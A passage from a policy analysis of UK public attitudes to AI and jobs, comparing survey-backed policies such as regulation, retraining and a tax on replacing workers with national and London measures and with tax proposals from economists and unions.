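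- **Pay:** firms could pass the gains to customers as lower prices, or to staff as time off. When Opinium asked separately about time off, 38% of the public preferred higher pay, 25% preferred shorter hours and 37% didn't know.

None of the five policies deals with people who retrain and still can't find work. A question about more generous unemployment benefits or a basic income would have been worth including.

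### Simperl and Duffy disagree

The two directors behind the survey drew different conclusions from it. Simperl said in the press release that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better, and that people want more of these tools. Duffy said the public's instinct is to move more carefully, and that a majority favour regulation and protecting jobs over fast adoption.

Simperl has a point about slowing down. Accepting a delay in exchange for something else isn't the same as asking for one, and Opinium never asked whether AI is developing too fast. Someone who wants safe AI and secure jobs might be happy to get both without a delay. The Greater London Authority heard something similar when it consulted Londoners, who generally supported innovation but also wanted fairness, transparency and a say for workers.

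However, in three of Opinium's questions people had to choose between speed and something else, and a majority gave up speed each time. The claim that people want more AI tools is harder to defend. Only 22% of the public disagreed with the statement that they would rather avoid AI, and only 27% thought AI would improve their lives. Simperl's description fits students much better, since most of them use AI regularly and more than half are excited about the jobs it could create.

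Duffy's reading is closer to the figures, and "instinct" is a good word for these views, since a fifth to a quarter of people haven't yet taken a side. He goes slightly too far in saying that the majority also favours "employer-backed plans for retraining", because the tax was the only option in the survey that would make employers contribute. Asking people directly whether AI development is too fast, too slow or about right would show how far Simperl and Duffy disagree.

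### What the government has done

Ministers have mostly tried to speed up AI adoption. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, planned for Britain to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7, according to *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. Liz Kendall repeated that goal to business leaders in June 2026, when she was still in the cabinet. The goal doesn't contradict the survey outright, since 53% of the public accepted slower adoption only if it meant protecting jobs. But the government has not said whether it would choose faster adoption or job protection if it couldn't have both.

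The government's main policy for workers is training. Every adult in the UK can take free courses through the AI Skills Boost programme, which aims to train 10 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, by 2030. Kendall said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that the programme had delivered 1.7 million courses by April. The number of people trained may be lower, because one person can take several courses.

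Learning to use AI is also different from retraining after losing a job to it. A payroll clerk replaced by AI may need to become an electrician or a teaching assistant, and would need an income during the months or years of training. A short course on AI would be more useful to a clerk who still has a job.

The Union Learning Fund, which pays for training at work, is closer to what the survey described. A Conservative government had scrapped it, and the Chancellor, John Healey, restored it in September, which the TUC (2026) called a "real boost" for workers. But the fund isn't specifically for people displaced by AI, and it doesn't guarantee anyone a place. Some local schemes are tiny. Four projects in Barnsley, for groups including care workers, builders and women returning to work, will share just over £800,000, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment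 and builders* (2026).

The government is also funding research into how AI affects jobs. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint unit of the Treasury and the technology department that will collect data on AI adoption and study its effects on particular occupations and on the distribution of income. That could eventually test the public's belief about who gains. In a parliamentary answer on 16 November, Andrew Western said the October Budget had given the institute £23 million. He said there was "little evidence" that employers were currently replacing workers with AI. He also said the government would expect data centres that receive its help to create jobs and offer paid apprenticeships.

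The measure closest to regulation is an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute tests new AI systems and develops technical standards. This work could help a regulator, but testing a system doesn't give anyone the power to keep it off the market. Healey promised an approach to AI that "doesn't leave workers behind".

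More government action may follow soon. Around the start of December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. Freedman (2026) reports this in *What's Plan B?* and describes a "last minute scramble" to add AI to the government's ten-year plan. He also points out that a recent report on youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn assumes there will be plenty of jobs and has no alternative plan in case AI makes them scarce.

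### What London has done

The need to act is more urgent in London. About 46% of its workers are in occupations where generative AI could automate a significant share of tasks, compared with 38% across the UK, and unemployment among Londoners aged 16–24 is just under 25%.

The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, set up the AI and Jobs Taskforce under the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox. It reported on 21 July, and he accepted its three recommendations the same day, as the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026) explains:

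- **An early action system** would combine job market data with reports from employers, so that City Hall notices problems before they become a crisis.
- **An AI at Work Partnership** would bring employers, workers and educators together to redesign jobs instead of simply automating them.
- **A Future Ready Guarantee** would give young Londoners a way to show employers skills such as judgement and communication. Despite its name, it doesn't guarantee anyone a job or retraining.

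The £30 million in the announcement's title has less to do with displaced workers than it might seem. According to IFOW's *Mayor of London accepts all AI and Jobs Taskforce recommendations*, £10.5 million will help around 6,000 young people who are out of work and education, or about £1,750 each, and £7.3 million will pay for careers advice in around 725 schools and colleges. The remaining £12 million helps small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. (City Hall gave IFOW, the Institute for the Future of Work, a grant for its Taskforce research.)

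The Taskforce found that around 600,000 Londoners work in occupations highly exposed to AI and are less able to adapt. They mostly do clerical and administrative work, earn less than the London average and are disproportionately women. Even if City Hall spent the whole £30 million on them, that would be about £50 each.

Progress was modest by November. Wright (2026) reports in *Can London get the best of AI* that an early-warning dashboard was due in the New Year and work had started on new routes into financial services jobs. Khan's policy chief, Natan Doron, told the same conference that governments had seemed "too boosterish" about AI while the public worried about jobs.

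Business and unions both welcomed the Taskforce's work. In *Mayor right to recognise that London is at sharp end*, Muniya Barua of the employers' group BusinessLDN praised the Taskforce's focus on skills, better data and working with employers. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC, who sat on the Taskforce, said workers needed to be part of the decisions. Agreeing on a partnership and a dashboard is easier than agreeing on a tax, and the Taskforce did not have to settle the question of tax, because taxation, regulation, employment law and welfare were outside its remit or beyond London's powers.

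Compared with the five policies in the survey, the measures so far look like this:

| Policy tested | Public support | Nearest national measure | Nearest London measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close regulation | 66% | More money for testing AI systems | None; outside its remit or powers |
| Protecting jobs, even if growth is weaker | 53% | None; the goal is faster adoption | AI at Work Partnership |
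| Guaranteed retraining | 53% | Free AI courses and the Union Learning Fund, without a guarantee | Careers and job support for young people |
| Tax on replacing workers | 53% | None | None; outside its remit or powers |
| Higher pay from productivity gains | 58% | None | None |

General employment law offers some protection, such as the duty to consult staff before large redundancies, but it isn't specific to job losses caused by AI. Retraining is the only one of the five policies where the government has gone much of the way towards what the public chose, and even there it has mostly offered AI courses to people who already have jobs. Only the tax and higher pay have no counterpart, and these are the two policies that would take money directly from employers.

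### Should companies pay when they replace workers?

The best argument for a tax on replacing workers is that Britain already taxes companies for employing them. Employer National Insurance adds £3,750 to the cost of a worker on £30,000 (15% of the £25,000 above the threshold). If an AI system could do the same job for £32,000 a year, the company would save £1,750 by switching, even though the system costs more than the worker's wage. The government would lose the £3,750 and the worker's income tax, and might have to pay for benefits and retraining. A charge on the company could cancel out the incentive to switch and cover some of the government's costs.

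Korinek and Lockwood take the loss of revenue seriously, since about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. Yet they oppose taxing robots or computing power for now, because that would discourage the investment that makes the economy more productive. They compare it to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

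Instead they would tax AI services when consumers buy them. One version is a token tax, a charge on the small pieces of text that AI models produce. It would apply to a chatbot someone uses at home but not to AI a company uses in its work. This might raise money without discouraging investment, but a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay nothing. Most of the British public chose a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

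Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents, meaning profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. If an AI company had a monopoly and earned £10 billion when £2 billion would have been enough to keep it investing, the government could in principle tax the other £8 billion without changing the company's decisions. Compared with a tax on replacing workers, this better fits the public's belief about who will gain. In practice, it is hard to tell how much profit would have been enough.

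A tax on replacing workers is even harder to define. The Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* argues that nobody can clearly define a robot for a robot tax, and that there is no reason to penalise one labour-saving device more than another. Replacement by AI is just as hard to define. A tax might catch a firm that makes ten clerks redundant but miss one that leaves ten vacancies unfilled, or a new competitor that never hires any clerks. A magazine that stops commissioning illustrators cuts no jobs at all. Many job cuts also have more than one cause, so managers facing a tax bill would blame rising costs.

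The tax could also put cautious employers off hiring, much as strict dismissal laws may, because replacing a worker later might cost them thousands of pounds.

A token tax that included business use would avoid the need to define when AI has replaced a worker, but Britain would struggle to run one alone. In IPPR's *Taxing times*, the political scientist Ben Ansell suggests such a tax as a future option that would probably need international cooperation. British firms would otherwise pay a tax that their foreign rivals didn't, and the government would have to audit AI companies based in the United States and China, as The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports. Ansell proposes a tax on unearned rents for the extreme case in which a few people own most of the wealth from AI.

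American politicians are considering similar ideas. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a proposal to spend the tax revenue on work such as building homes and caring for children and older people if AI causes mass unemployment. The American think tank ITEP (2026) doesn't endorse any single AI tax, but suggests measures including stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations.

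Even among employers, 49% chose a tax. One reason may be that most have not cut jobs or hiring because of AI, so they can imagine someone else paying it. BusinessLDN (2026) calls the question of who pays for retraining "critical" in its advice to the Taskforce.

Unions are more interested in taxing technology companies than the employers who use their products. In September the TUC's annual congress unanimously backed strengthening the digital services tax, which Britain charges on the revenues of large search, social media and marketplace companies. The Freelance's *TUC backs NUJ on tech tax and BBC* (2026) reports that the journalists' union, the NUJ, wants the money to fund public service journalism, arguing that technology companies use publishers' work without paying for it. The NUJ's *TUC Congress 2026* (2026) proposes a 6% windfall tax, but neither tax would charge companies for replacing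 their staff.

The opposite approach is to reward employers who retrain their staff. London's Taskforce wants the national government to test "AI Transition Incentives" for employers that invest in helping their workforce adapt. Employers would presumably prefer this to a tax, but some of the money would go to firms that were planning to retrain people anyway.

The tax in the survey was meant to pay for retraining, but the government doesn't need a special tax for that unless job losses are very large. Retraining 100,000 people a year at £5,000 each would cost £500 million, less than a thousandth of what the government raises in tax. The Tony Blair Institute's main scenario has roughly that many redundancies at its peak. The government could guarantee retraining without first working out which companies had replaced which workers with AI.
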